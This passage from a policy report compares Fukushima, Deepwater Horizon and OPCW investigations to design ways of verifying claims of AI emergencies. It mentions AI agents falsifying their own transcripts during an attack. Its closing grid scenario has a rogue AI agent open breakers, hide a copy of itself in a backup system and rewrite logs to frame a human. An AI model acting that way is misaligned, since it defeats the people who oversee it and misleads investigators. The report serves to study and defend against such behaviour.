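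If shaking alone had broken safety equipment, other Japanese reactors might have needed stronger pipes as well as better protection against tsunamis. TEPCO was confident that the tsunami, not the earthquake, had disabled the essential equipment. The government committee also thought the tsunami was responsible, noting that the emergency generators had started after the earthquake and stopped only when the water came. The private commission considered earthquake damage unlikely. But radiation kept everyone from inspecting the equipment, and all four inquiries wanted further checks.

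Only the Diet commission maintained that the earthquake might have done critical damage, especially at reactor 1. Tanaka, who helped write that part of its report, describes three pieces of evidence:

- TEPCO had announced that the second and larger tsunami wave arrived at 15:35. A lawyer working for the commission discovered that this was when the wave passed a gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore, so it would have reached the plant at about 15:37. An operator's testimony indicated that one of reactor 1's generators had stopped by 15:36.
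- Operators at reactor 1 heard no noise from the valves that release excess pressure, although operators at reactors 2 and 3 heard theirs clearly. A leaking pipe could have kept the pressure too low for the valves to open.
- An analysis by a government safety organisation, which worked through the possible causes one by one, could not exclude a small leak.

None of this is strong evidence of earthquake damage. The first argument depends on a difference of about a minute between one recorded or remembered time and one estimated time. The commission checked the second by asking operators at other plants. Some of them had heard nothing even though their valves had certainly opened, but their reactors had a different design. Failing to rule out a leak is also much weaker evidence than finding one.

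Starting two weeks after the explosion at reactor 1, Tanaka had also argued publicly that the earthquake might have broken the reactor's pipes. His co-chairman in the group that studied the accident had edited a 2011 book, *Abolishing Nuclear Power Plants*. Tanaka says he dreaded having to judge his own theory. A verifier who takes no money from the industry can still have a strong reason to prefer one answer.

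Japan's new nuclear regulator re-examined the question and concluded in October 2014 that the tsunami had disabled the generators. The Diet commission's doubt was probably mistaken, and it took another two years to settle. But the commission also exposed an error in TEPCO's timeline. TEPCO admitted in writing that the published times came from the offshore gauge, yet its final report still gave them as the times the waves had arrived.

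### What each inquiry added

Lukner and Sakaki found that the reports mostly agreed on the fundamental problems, though TEPCO's differed on some points. The three other inquiries blamed both TEPCO and the regulators for failing to prepare for a severe accident, and rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen such a large tsunami.

The private commission lacked powers but had some of the best evidence against that claim. It found that a TEPCO department had simulated a larger tsunami in 2006 and that senior company officials had dismissed the result as "academic". It also traced how Japanese officials and companies had come to treat a severe accident as inconceivable.

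The Diet commission described how the power companies had captured their regulators, a subject the government committee had largely avoided. The commission's report says that many facts about the collusion might never have come out without an inquiry independent of the government. The commission had an interest in showing its own value, but the gap in the government committee's report supports this claim.

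TEPCO's employees knew the plant best and had the easiest access to its records. But their report defended the company's preparations and partly blamed the regulator for not passing on an American safety guideline. After a public outcry, TEPCO abandoned many of these views in late 2012 and early 2013 and accepted findings from the other three inquiries. If TEPCO had been the only verifier, Japan's official account would have been that the tsunami was unforeseeable.

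After the four inquiries, people still had to decide which account to believe. The inquiries disagreed about whether TEPCO had planned to abandon the plant and what had happened in reactor 2, according to a press account quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Investigations Into Fukushima Accident Disagree on Key Points*. Watanabe, Yonomoto and colleagues (2013) wrote a 15-page technical comparison that also covered an analysis by the old regulator. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan also held an inquiry, which International House of Japan (2026) lists with the others.

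### Who could touch the blowout preventer?

Radiation kept investigators away from the main evidence at Fukushima, but those investigating the Deepwater Horizon disaster could reach theirs and fought over who could handle it. On 20 April 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the rig, killing 11 people and releasing oil for 87 days. The blowout preventer, a 300-ton assembly of valves on the sea floor, should have sealed the well.

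A joint team from the US Coast Guard and the Interior Department took custody of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer and kept it at a NASA site in New Orleans, according to Quality Digest's *DNV to Help Investigate Gulf Oil Spill* (2010). The team hired DNV, a Norwegian certification company, to examine it. Dittrick (2010) reported in *Agencies discuss access to Deepwater Horizon BOP* that only six outside experts could follow the work up close. One seat each went to BP, which was drilling the well; Transocean, which owned the rig; Cameron, which had made the device; the Justice Department; the people suing the companies; and the Chemical Safety Board. Other parties watched on closed-circuit television.

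A congressional committee had asked the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, to investigate this one, and the board wanted two seats. In December 2010, five weeks after testing began, its chairman demanded that Transocean and Cameron staff be removed from any hands-on role. According to Snow, in *Macondo well BOP examination compromised, CSB chief tells Bromwich*, he also objected that DNV had audited the rig's safety in 2007 and advised Transocean on blowout preventers, and that the Interior Department had overseen the rig. He wanted a neutral third party to supervise the tests.

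The Hindu reported that the companies' staff could watch and advise but did not run the tests. One Transocean employee had worked as a consultant to DNV until being removed, according to Lincoln Daily News (2010). The Interior Department's drilling bureau said that the companies had otherwise contributed their expertise appropriately. That view was reasonable, because nobody knew the device better than Cameron. KUNC's *Blowout Preventer Theory Debated in Oil Spill Inquiry* (2011) reported that Cameron's lawyer later got DNV's investigator to admit in testimony that he had never seen a blowout preventer before this case. As at Fukushima, it was hard to find people who were both independent and experienced.

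DNV concluded in March 2011 that faulty design and a bent piece of drill pipe had stopped the device from sealing the well, according to Insurance Journal (2011). BP and the Board both wanted more tests. A court let BP carry them out at its own expense, but the Board was excluded from this second phase and obtained the documents, photographs and videos only afterwards.

### A different account four years later

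The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its own finding on the Deepwater Horizon blowout in June 2014. It agreed with other inquiries that the pipe had bent, but disagreed about when and why. The others had assumed that the pipe buckled days after the blowout began. *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) puts the buckling in the first minutes.

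In its account, the crew closed rams that sealed the space around the pipe, which briefly stopped the flow. This left much higher pressure inside the pipe than outside, which made the pipe bow sideways, an effect engineers call "effective compression". The emergency blades probably closed that night, but part of the pipe was outside their reach, so they punctured it instead of cutting and sealing it. If this is right, a pipe could buckle in a well that looks safely shut, and crews elsewhere would need to know that.

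The finding rests on pressure records and calculations, because nobody saw the pipe bend. Hart Energy's *CSB Applies New Term to Explain Macondo Drillpipe Buckling* questioned why one agency's model should displace all the others. The idea was also less new than the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's announcement suggested. The Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* (2014), written by its contractor, acknowledges that Transocean had considered the effect in an appendix and that the National Academy of Engineering had mentioned it without pursuing it.

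At least seven other reports on the disaster came out before the end of 2011. The Board took much longer partly because Transocean resisted its subpoenas, arguing that the Board had no authority to investigate the accident. A federal court rejected this argument almost three years after the blowout. An appeals court then refused to let Transocean withhold its internal investigation documents during its appeal, according to Safety+Health's *Transocean must provide Deepwater Horizon documents to CSB, court rules*.

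### The theory for and against duplication

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication between agencies, which administrators tend to see as waste, can be a cheap way to make government reliable. He started from the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that adding spare parts can make a machine more reliable than any of its components. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau as saying that arithmetic increases in redundancy bring geometric increases in reliability. For example, three independent sets of brakes cost three times as much as one, but all three are far less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone.

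Landau also thought that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, according to Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). TEPCO's tsunami times are a good example, because it took another inquiry to recognise what they measured.

Agencies, unlike backup brakes, know about each other. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticises earlier work for treating what agencies do as fixed, when they can choose how hard to work. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan asked whether more guards would make nuclear plants safer after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and described three ways extra safeguards can backfire.

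An added part can cause a failure that destroys all the others. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that catches fire, and he assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. Suppose that each engine fails on 10% of flights, a figure far too high for real engines but easy to work with, and that the aircraft can fly on any one engine. The chance of losing an aircraft with n engines is then

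1 − 0.96ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

where the first part covers at least one destructive failure and the last covers every engine failing harmlessly. This gives 10% for one engine, 8.2% for two and 11.5% for three. The second engine helps, but the third makes the aircraft more dangerous than it was with one.

People can also rely on each other to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. Yagawa came close to this when he defended his panel by saying that TEPCO's staff were not the kind of people who lie. Similarly, each of three AI verifiers might assume that another had checked whether the logs were complete.

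Sagan's third problem is that having a backup may lead people to take more risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working. Managers went ahead with the launch after an official reminded them of the second seal, and the cold disabled both seals, according to Sagan's account in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A developer could likewise release a model it has doubts about because several institutes will be watching it.

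These are warnings rather than measurements, as Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise work independently, the group does best with two members and is useless with six. Bunn assumed instead that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The group then does best with about five members and never becomes useless. Nobody knows which assumption fits real guards, let alone AI verifiers, but exercises could help to find out.

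*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three problems. A simulation can show that a problem is possible under its assumptions, but not how common it is.

### Duplicating analysis and duplicating access

The Board based its disagreement with earlier inquiries on a second analysis of much the same tests. That analysis required data that took years to get, but not a second blowout preventer or a second set of tests, which might have damaged the evidence. The main costs of a second analysis are salaries and computing, while giving a second party access can lead to lawsuits, security risks and more interruptions for witnesses.

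AI evidence should be easier to share than a 300-ton machine, because a developer can give identical transcripts to five teams. But some of it is more fragile, since logging into a compromised server can change its files. One team should therefore make a verified copy before anyone else starts work.

The risk of sharing also rises with each recipient. If five verifiers each held a copy of a model's weights, and each had an independent 1% chance of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 4.9%. The check could therefore cause an emergency of its own, which is Sagan's first problem. The verifiers could avoid the extra copies by testing the model on the developer's machines, but the developer would then control more of the test.

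Secrecy rules can force later investigators to repeat work. Members of the Diet commission are permanently barred from disclosing facts they learned that are not in its report. One of its staff lost his contract after describing its planned methods in a lecture. A verifier that could pass its interview records to another, under the same confidentiality rules, would spare witnesses a second round of questions. But any mistakes in the first verifier's questions would affect the second's work, so the second should still be able to question the most important witnesses again.

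### Small budgets and few teams

Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of CAISSI, the US testing centre, at 15 million dollars and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at almost 90 million. The Associated Press had put CAISSI's budget at 10 million, so the British institute has roughly six to nine times as much. The Americans also have more to test, with 59 notable models from US developers last year and one from British developers, according to a Stanford count that Lee and Hedlin cite. Even at 15 million dollars, CAISSI's budget comes to about 250,000 dollars for each American model, less than the 400,000 dollars' worth of computing that METR used on a single incident.

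More money would not immediately produce more investigators. METR investigated OpenAI's July incident, planned to investigate Anthropic's, and tests both companies' models, so a second large incident in the same month could leave one of the companies without an experienced outside team. If the law required three verifiers for each claim, two simultaneous claims would need six teams. Bunn warned that hiring guards in a hurry could weaken background checks and shorten training, and the same could happen when hiring verifiers who would have access to a developer's secrets.

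Lee and Hedlin write that China's government has wide authority over technology companies, but that many of the most experienced technical people work in private institutes that cannot demand access to advanced models. Japan's private commission likewise could not demand evidence from TEPCO. In such cases, giving an existing team the right to see evidence could do more good than paying for another team without it.

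### Decisions that cannot wait for an inquiry

The private Fukushima inquiry was the first to finish, almost a year after the accident. DNV delivered its finding 11 months after the oil well blew out. Even with willing hosts, METR needed four weeks from its first visit, while the attack it was investigating had gained administrator access in less than 13 hours.

On the evening of the Fukushima accident, Japan's government declared a nuclear emergency and ordered people near the plant to leave. It did not need to know whether the earthquake or the tsunami had done the damage, because either way the reactors were losing their cooling. In an AI emergency, a government could similarly cut off affected systems before it knows whom to sanction.

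Kan badly needed expert advice, and one competent adviser would have helped him more at the time than four later inquiries. When he asked whether pumping seawater into reactor 1 could restart the nuclear reaction, neither the regulator's deputy head nor the chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission gave him an adequate answer, according to the government committee.

He also lacked timely information from the operator. The flow improved greatly after 15 March, four days into the crisis, when the government set up a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's offices. The government committee recommended a system that would give officials the necessary information at their own premises, so that they would not have to work from the operator's offices again. For AI, a government could arrange in advance for developers to send preserved logs to its chosen verifiers within hours of a claim. The verifiers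 could then start the same day, without first negotiating over what they may see.

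## Can one official finding rest on several independent checks?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, publishes a single finding on each case. The OPCW splits its samples among separate laboratories and combines their results in one report. A government could have AI emergency claims checked in the same way, with one body responsible for the finding and several others testing the evidence.

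### How the laboratories work

Inspectors seal each sample and keep a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who handles it. In the inspection procedure that OPCW describes, they divide a sample into eight parts. They use two for tests on the spot and keep five in case outside laboratories need them. The inspected state gets the remaining part, so it can repeat a test if it doubts the result.

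Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, at least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample that needs off-site testing. The OPCW's Director-General chooses the laboratories, and his staff compile the results into the report. The treaty's sampling provisions contain no rule for what happens if the laboratories disagree.

The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation. According to OPCW (2021), a laboratory needs outside accreditation and must normally take a proficiency test at least once a year. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B. A laboratory that fails can lose its designation, and with it the right to analyse real samples. The OPCW does not publicly disclose which laboratories worked on a case.

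A diagram by Atas shows a laboratory receiving a real sample together with a blank, which contains none of the chemicals in question, and a control, to which the OPCW has added one. If the laboratory misses the added chemical, its failure to find anything in the real sample means little. If it reports one of these chemicals in the blank, nobody should trust its positive results.

These laboratories are not fully independent because they use similar instruments and contribute to a shared database of about 5,000 compounds. A new agent might be missing from that database, so the laboratories could make the same error. When investigating an alleged attack, however, the analysts also look for chemicals outside the database.

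### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, along with his daughter and a policeman. Eight days later, Prime Minister Theresa May told parliament that government scientists had identified the agent as a novichok, a type developed in the Soviet Union, and that Russia was very probably responsible. On 14 March she announced that Britain would expel 23 Russian diplomats, as McLeish recounts in *The Skripal case*.

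The main OPCW team arrived on 21 March at Britain's request. Its members collected environmental samples and took blood from all three victims. According to OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), the team split the samples in front of a British expert and gave Britain one part of each. The environmental samples went to two laboratories and the blood samples went to two others. The team also obtained parts of the samples that British officials had collected earlier, to check Britain's own analysis.

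The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) states that the laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The report came out on 12 April, 20 days after the samples reached the OPCW's laboratory. It did not identify the chemical's source or who had used it. May's case against Russia also relied on Russia's past production of such agents and its record of assassinations, which the laboratories had not examined.

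Britain had also controlled the sites for 17 days before the team arrived. Seals and signatures cannot show what happened to evidence before it was sealed. The blood evidence is more convincing because the OPCW team saw the patients, checked their identities and took the samples itself.

The finding came too late to guide the first response. Britain had expelled the 23 diplomats 29 days earlier, and its allies had already made most of their more than 150 expulsions. A government can reverse an expulsion fairly easily if the claim turns out to be wrong, so expelling diplomats before a finding is easier to defend than launching a military attack before one.

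Russia proposed a joint inquiry in which its own participation would be mandatory. Only six members of the OPCW's Executive Council voted for it.

### The claim about BZ

On 14 April, Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that a Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, in the Salisbury samples. According to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts' conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*, he asked why the OPCW had left this out of its report. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that he said NATO countries had possessed BZ, but the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. If the samples had contained BZ, the case against Russia would have looked much weaker.

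Four days later, OPCW Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü gave the explanation in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The OPCW laboratory had put 3Q, a chemical used to make BZ, in the control sample. Both laboratories that received the control correctly reported 3Q. The chemical had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury.

The control had therefore worked, but somebody who saw the result out of context could present it as evidence suppressed by the OPCW. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* points out other problems with Lavrov's statement. Lavrov himself had confirmed that the laboratory found a novichok, and the Soviet Union had in fact possessed a variant of BZ.

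The OPCW's answer is convincing, but outsiders had to trust its account of what was in the control. The OPCW does not give states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal who did the work. Spiez said its contract stopped it from confirming or denying anything. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, demanded all the data.

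Secrecy protects the laboratories from pressure, but here it also prevented one of them from contradicting Lavrov. The OPCW could have avoided this problem by giving several states a sealed description of the control sample before the tests began. Opening it afterwards would have supported the OPCW's answer without naming a laboratory.

### Navalny

The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill in Russia on 20 August 2020 and was soon in a Berlin hospital. Germany said he had been exposed to a novichok, and laboratories in France and Sweden agreed, according to the Arms Control Association. An OPCW team then watched hospital staff take blood and urine samples from him on 6 September. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) says two designated laboratories found signs of a nerve agent similar in structure to the novichoks on the treaty's list but not itself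 listed.

That report came 47 days after the poisoning, and Germany controlled much of the process. It limited the mission to taking samples from Navalny and shared no other information. The OPCW sent the samples out only after Germany asked it to on 11 September, five days after collecting them.

According to Sputnik (2020), Russia complained that the German, French and Swedish laboratories, and apparently the OPCW's two as well, had links to the same Western political and military bloc. A shared alliance could cause correlated errors, though it is unlikely to make five laboratories find the same chemical. The OPCW could not respond by naming its two laboratories, but it offered to receive samples from Russia and send them straight to designated laboratories, according to OPCW (2020). This was better than reassurance because it would have given Russia a way to test the finding.

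### Douma and the question of blame

A verifier is not secure if an ally of the accused can block the renewal of its mandate. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigation blamed several attacks on Syria's government, an ally of Russia. Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate in October 2017 and blocked two more attempts in November. The mandate ended that month, as a text held by Policy Commons also describes.

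When a suspected chemical attack took place on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, no international body had the job of naming the attacker. The OPCW could investigate only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites on 14 April, before inspectors had entered the town. The full team reached Damascus the next day, but security risks kept it out of Douma for almost another week, according to OPCW (2018). The team planned to split its samples among designated laboratories after the visits, Diplomat Magazine (2018) reported.

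The OPCW's final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to conclude that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon. Most of the later argument was about two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace beside a hole in the concrete and the other on a bed under a damaged ceiling. Their positions are important because only the Syrian government's side had aircraft. If someone had placed the cylinders by hand instead of dropping them from the air, the attack might have been staged to blame the government.

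In May 2019 a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, concluded that both cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from the air. The final report had not mentioned this. In another leak, a second inspector protested that an edited draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. Leaked notes suggested that toxicologists consulted in 2018 thought the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

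Critics argue that managers replaced the findings of people who had gone to Syria with a conclusion that suited the countries that had carried out the air strikes. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, supported calls to give the dissenting inspectors a hearing. The critics' best point is that the OPCW did not publish Henderson's analysis beside its own and explain why it disagreed.

An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW into the leaks reported in February 2020 that both men had breached confidentiality. Fernando Arias, by then Director-General, said that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding team and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis. Both facts are reasons to give their views less weight. But the inquiry was about the breach of confidentiality, so it could not show whether Henderson's engineering was wrong.

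Separate laboratories working in parallel could not settle this either. They can identify chlorine compounds in a piece of wood, but they cannot tell how a cylinder came to be on a bed. The OPCW consulted outside engineers on that question, but it alone chose which analysis to rely on, interpreted the wider evidence and wrote the conclusion.

In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. No state has a veto at the OPCW, unlike in the Security Council. In January 2023 the new investigation team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders at Douma, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people. The team considered and rejected the possibility that the attack was staged. It also concluded that the gas had reached very high concentrations inside the building, which helps to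 explain why people died so quickly.

The official account is probably right. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medics told the news agency AFP that officials had pressured them to deny the attack to investigators. But the report naming the attacker took almost five years, and for much of that time the Syrian and Russian governments could quote inspectors whose arguments the OPCW had left out.

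The treaty's rules for ordinary inspections let inspectors attach differing observations to their report. If the OPCW had done this for Douma, Russia would still have quoted Henderson, but readers would have found the reply to him in the same document.

### Splitting AI evidence

Logs are easy to copy, and a verifier can let others check that their copies are exact. The verifier calculates a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and gives it to several parties. Anyone who later receives a copy can repeat the calculation and compare the codes, which will almost certainly differ if even one character has changed.

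Several laboratories can also run the same model again in a copy of the original environment. A model does not always behave the same way twice, so they need to agree beforehand how many runs to do. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, a laboratory that runs it 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing it misbehave. With three such laboratories, the chance that at least one never sees it misbehave is 74%, even if all three work perfectly. The public might mistake their differing results for a disagreement between experts. If the laboratories pooled their 150 runs, the chance of never seeing the model misbehave would be only 4.8%.

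The lead body could also hide control cases among the real evidence. Each verifier might receive several sets of logs, with one from the incident, some from ordinary days and one from a staged attack carried out by a person. A verifier that reports a rogue AI system in logs from an ordinary day has shown that it is careless. A verifier with a 30% chance of making this mistake on each ordinary set would make it at least once in three sets 66% of the time.

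Making convincing controls would take skill, because a date or server name could reveal which logs are real. To avoid another BZ dispute, the lead body could list which sets were controls, add a long random number to prevent guessing, and publish a hash of the list and number together before testing began. Afterwards it could publish both, so that anyone could check that the list had not changed.

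### Where the comparison fails

In Salisbury and Berlin, the OPCW's experts watched as blood was drawn from the patients. Usually, nobody can watch an AI incident being recorded in the same way. A hash can show that a log hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that it was accurate to begin with. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts during the attack on Hugging Face, so hashing those transcripts the next day would have preserved the falsified parts.

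A hash doesn't help either if the developer chose which transcripts to release. So the body that holds the evidence has to make its own copy from the machines, or at least check what is missing, before anyone splits the evidence up.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and put today's best practice at the lowest. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

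Evidence from different sources offers more protection than extra copies of the same file. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors compare a state's declarations with their own measurements and with information from other sources, such as news reports or other governments. It recommends a similar approach for AI, starting with a public database of open information, which needs no developer's consent. The paper is about checking long-term commitments rather than emergencies, but the method suits both.

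### Rules for a combined arrangement

Having one lead investigator and publishing other participants' dissents is the easiest design to set up, since air-crash investigators already work this way under Annex 13. The design also needs to let participants publish after a fixed date, even if the lead never reports. Employees of the lead body should be able to attach a dissent too, which could have prevented much of the argument about Douma.

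The rules could also require a fixed number of confirmations, such as two out of three, and count them separately for the claims that the attack is continuing and that an AI system is responsible. Two verifiers who read the same log should not count as two sources of evidence.

Choosing verifiers by lot makes capture harder. If a government has captured two of 12 accredited verifiers and can choose a panel of three, it will choose both and control the majority. If officials draw the three at random, the chance that both are on the panel is 10 in 220, or 4.5%. The chance that at least one is on it is still 45%, so each verifier still needs to be checked. The draw should also guarantee a place for a verifier from outside the claimant's alliance, which would have weakened Russia's complaint about the Navalny tests. The names could stay secret during the work and be published with the finding.

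Requirements can also rise over time. Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed this for legislatures in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could act alone for about a week. A simple majority could then approve emergency powers for about two months, but a further two months would need 60% of the votes, the next two 70%, and every renewal after that 80%. A governing party with 55% of the seats could therefore approve the first two months alone, but it would need its opponents' votes for any renewal. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

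Ackerman was writing about politicians and terrorism, and applying the idea to verifiers is an imperfect analogy. Legislators decide whether to consent, so requiring more votes gives a minority more power. Verifiers report facts, and an attack can be real even if a third laboratory cannot confirm it. Also, if every verifier eventually had to agree, a single captured verifier could end the emergency.

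It would be safer to ask for more kinds of evidence at each renewal while keeping the required majority at two out of three. A government can reasonably have only one log after six hours. After two weeks, it should be able to produce something better or explain why it cannot.

### A claim about the power grid

Suppose that on a winter morning, circuit breakers open at 40 substations and two million people lose electricity. The government announces that a rogue AI system controls part of the grid. It asks for 30 days of emergency powers, including the power to shut down data centres and block internet traffic.

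The grid company keeps a central log of commands, and the AI agent it uses for maintenance has its own transcripts. Each substation has protective relays with small memories, but engineers must visit to read them. Universities record the grid's frequency from ordinary wall sockets, so they can confirm a large disturbance without anyone's permission, but not its cause.

Under one official verifier, the government gets all 30 days if that body confirms the claim. In uncoordinated parallel verification, parliament votes after hearing whatever findings exist. In the combined arrangement, a lead body copies and hashes the evidence in front of observers from the grid company and the opposition, then draws three verifiers by lot. The powers depend on these rules:

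| Period | What the government may do | What two of the three verifiers must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Disconnect affected equipment | Nothing yet |
| 72 hours to day 14 | Also order the suspected AI system offline | The attack is continuing |
| Day 14 to day 30 | Also shut down data centres and block traffic | The attack is continuing and an AI system is responsible, on evidence from two separate sources |

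If the verifiers do not confirm enough, the powers already in use end unless parliament votes to extend them, which takes 60% of the votes for one week and 70% for a second.

### If the claim is false

Imagine that a criminal opened the breakers with a stolen staff password, and the company's AI agent only read data. Ministers control the government's AI institute because they can dismiss its director at any time. The institute is the official verifier in the first arrangement, one of several verifiers in the second, and one of the three drawn by lot in the combined arrangement.

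| Time | One official verifier | Uncoordinated parallel verification | Combined arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | The institute confirms the claim, and the 30 days begin | The institute confirms the claim; a university can say only that the outage is real | The evidence has been copied, and nobody has reported on the cause |
| 72 hours | No outsider has seen the log | A newspaper publishes one page of the log, showing the stolen password; each side quotes the expert it likes | Power is back; two verifiers find that the attack has stopped, and the powers end |
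| 14 days | The powers are still in force | Two foreign institutes reject the claim, both relying on the leaked page; parliament has already voted for the powers | The lead blames a person with a stolen password and publishes the institute's dissent |

An honest official verifier with the central log could probably have reported that nothing pointed to the AI agent, and the government would not have received its powers. The first column shows how much the result depends on the institute's director.

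Under the combined arrangement, the captured institute can still get a false claim confirmed if just one of the other two verifiers makes a mistake. At the error rates assumed earlier, the panel would wrongly confirm the claim 19% of the time, compared with 2.8% if all three verifiers were honest.

Hidden control cases might not expose the institute either, because ministers have seen the original log and could tell the institute which set is real. Controls are better at detecting carelessness than at detecting a secret agreement with the party that supplied the evidence.

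A captured lead body could do worse damage, because it might copy only part of the evidence. That is the reason to have the opposition's observer present when the copying begins.

### If the claim is true but hard to confirm

In the hypothetical case where the emergency claim is true, the AI agent did open the breakers. It has left a copy of itself in a backup system and rewritten the central log to suggest that somebody used a stolen password. After six hours, the log looks exactly as it did in the false case. This time the captured verifier is a private laboratory that depends on contracts from the agent's developer.

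At 6 hours, an honest official verifier can only say that it has not established the claim, so the government must rely on its ordinary legal powers. Without coordination, the private laboratory quickly announces that a person was responsible, and the log seems to support this. Under the combined rules, the government can disconnect equipment before anyone knows the cause. Disconnecting it wastes time and money if the claim is false but could prevent further blackouts if the claim is true.

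By 72 hours, the company has cancelled the stolen password, and breakers have opened at another 12 substations. The official verifier suspects the log but still cannot confirm that an AI system is responsible, and the law in this example doesn't let it approve part of a claim. Without coordination, the experts still disagree about the cause, and parliament postpones its vote. In the combined arrangement, all three verifiers confirm that the attack is continuing, because even the captured laboratory can't deny a blackout. The government orders the AI agent offline, but the hidden copy keeps running.

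By day 14, engineers have read the relay memories at 30 of the 52 substations. The times stored there do not match the central log, so somebody or something has altered the log. In repeated tests, the same model opens breakers in 3 of 150 runs.

An honest official verifier might now accept the claim, since it has to persuade only itself. Of the three arrangements, this one reaches the right answer fastest. If several verifiers work without coordination, a university that has obtained the relay data reaches the same conclusion, but the developer quotes the private laboratory and asks parliament to wait until experts agree.

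In this case, the combined arrangement misses a real emergency. One verifier confirms that an AI system is responsible. Another agrees that the log is false but thinks a skilled person could have changed it. The captured laboratory rejects the claim. That leaves one confirmation out of three, which is too few to accept it. At the error rates assumed earlier, a panel will miss a true claim 36% of the time if one member is determined to reject it.

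Parliament can still keep the narrower powers for another week if 60% of its members agree. Suppose the government has 55% of the seats, so it has to show the opposition the relay data and win some opposition votes. Five days later, engineers find the agent's copy in the backup system, and the undecided verifier changes its mind.

The extra week is useful only if the opposition acts in good faith, since opponents could let the powers lapse just to embarrass the government. But a government with 65% of the seats could extend its powers for a week after a false claim without any opposition votes. It would need those votes only when the requirement rose to 70%.
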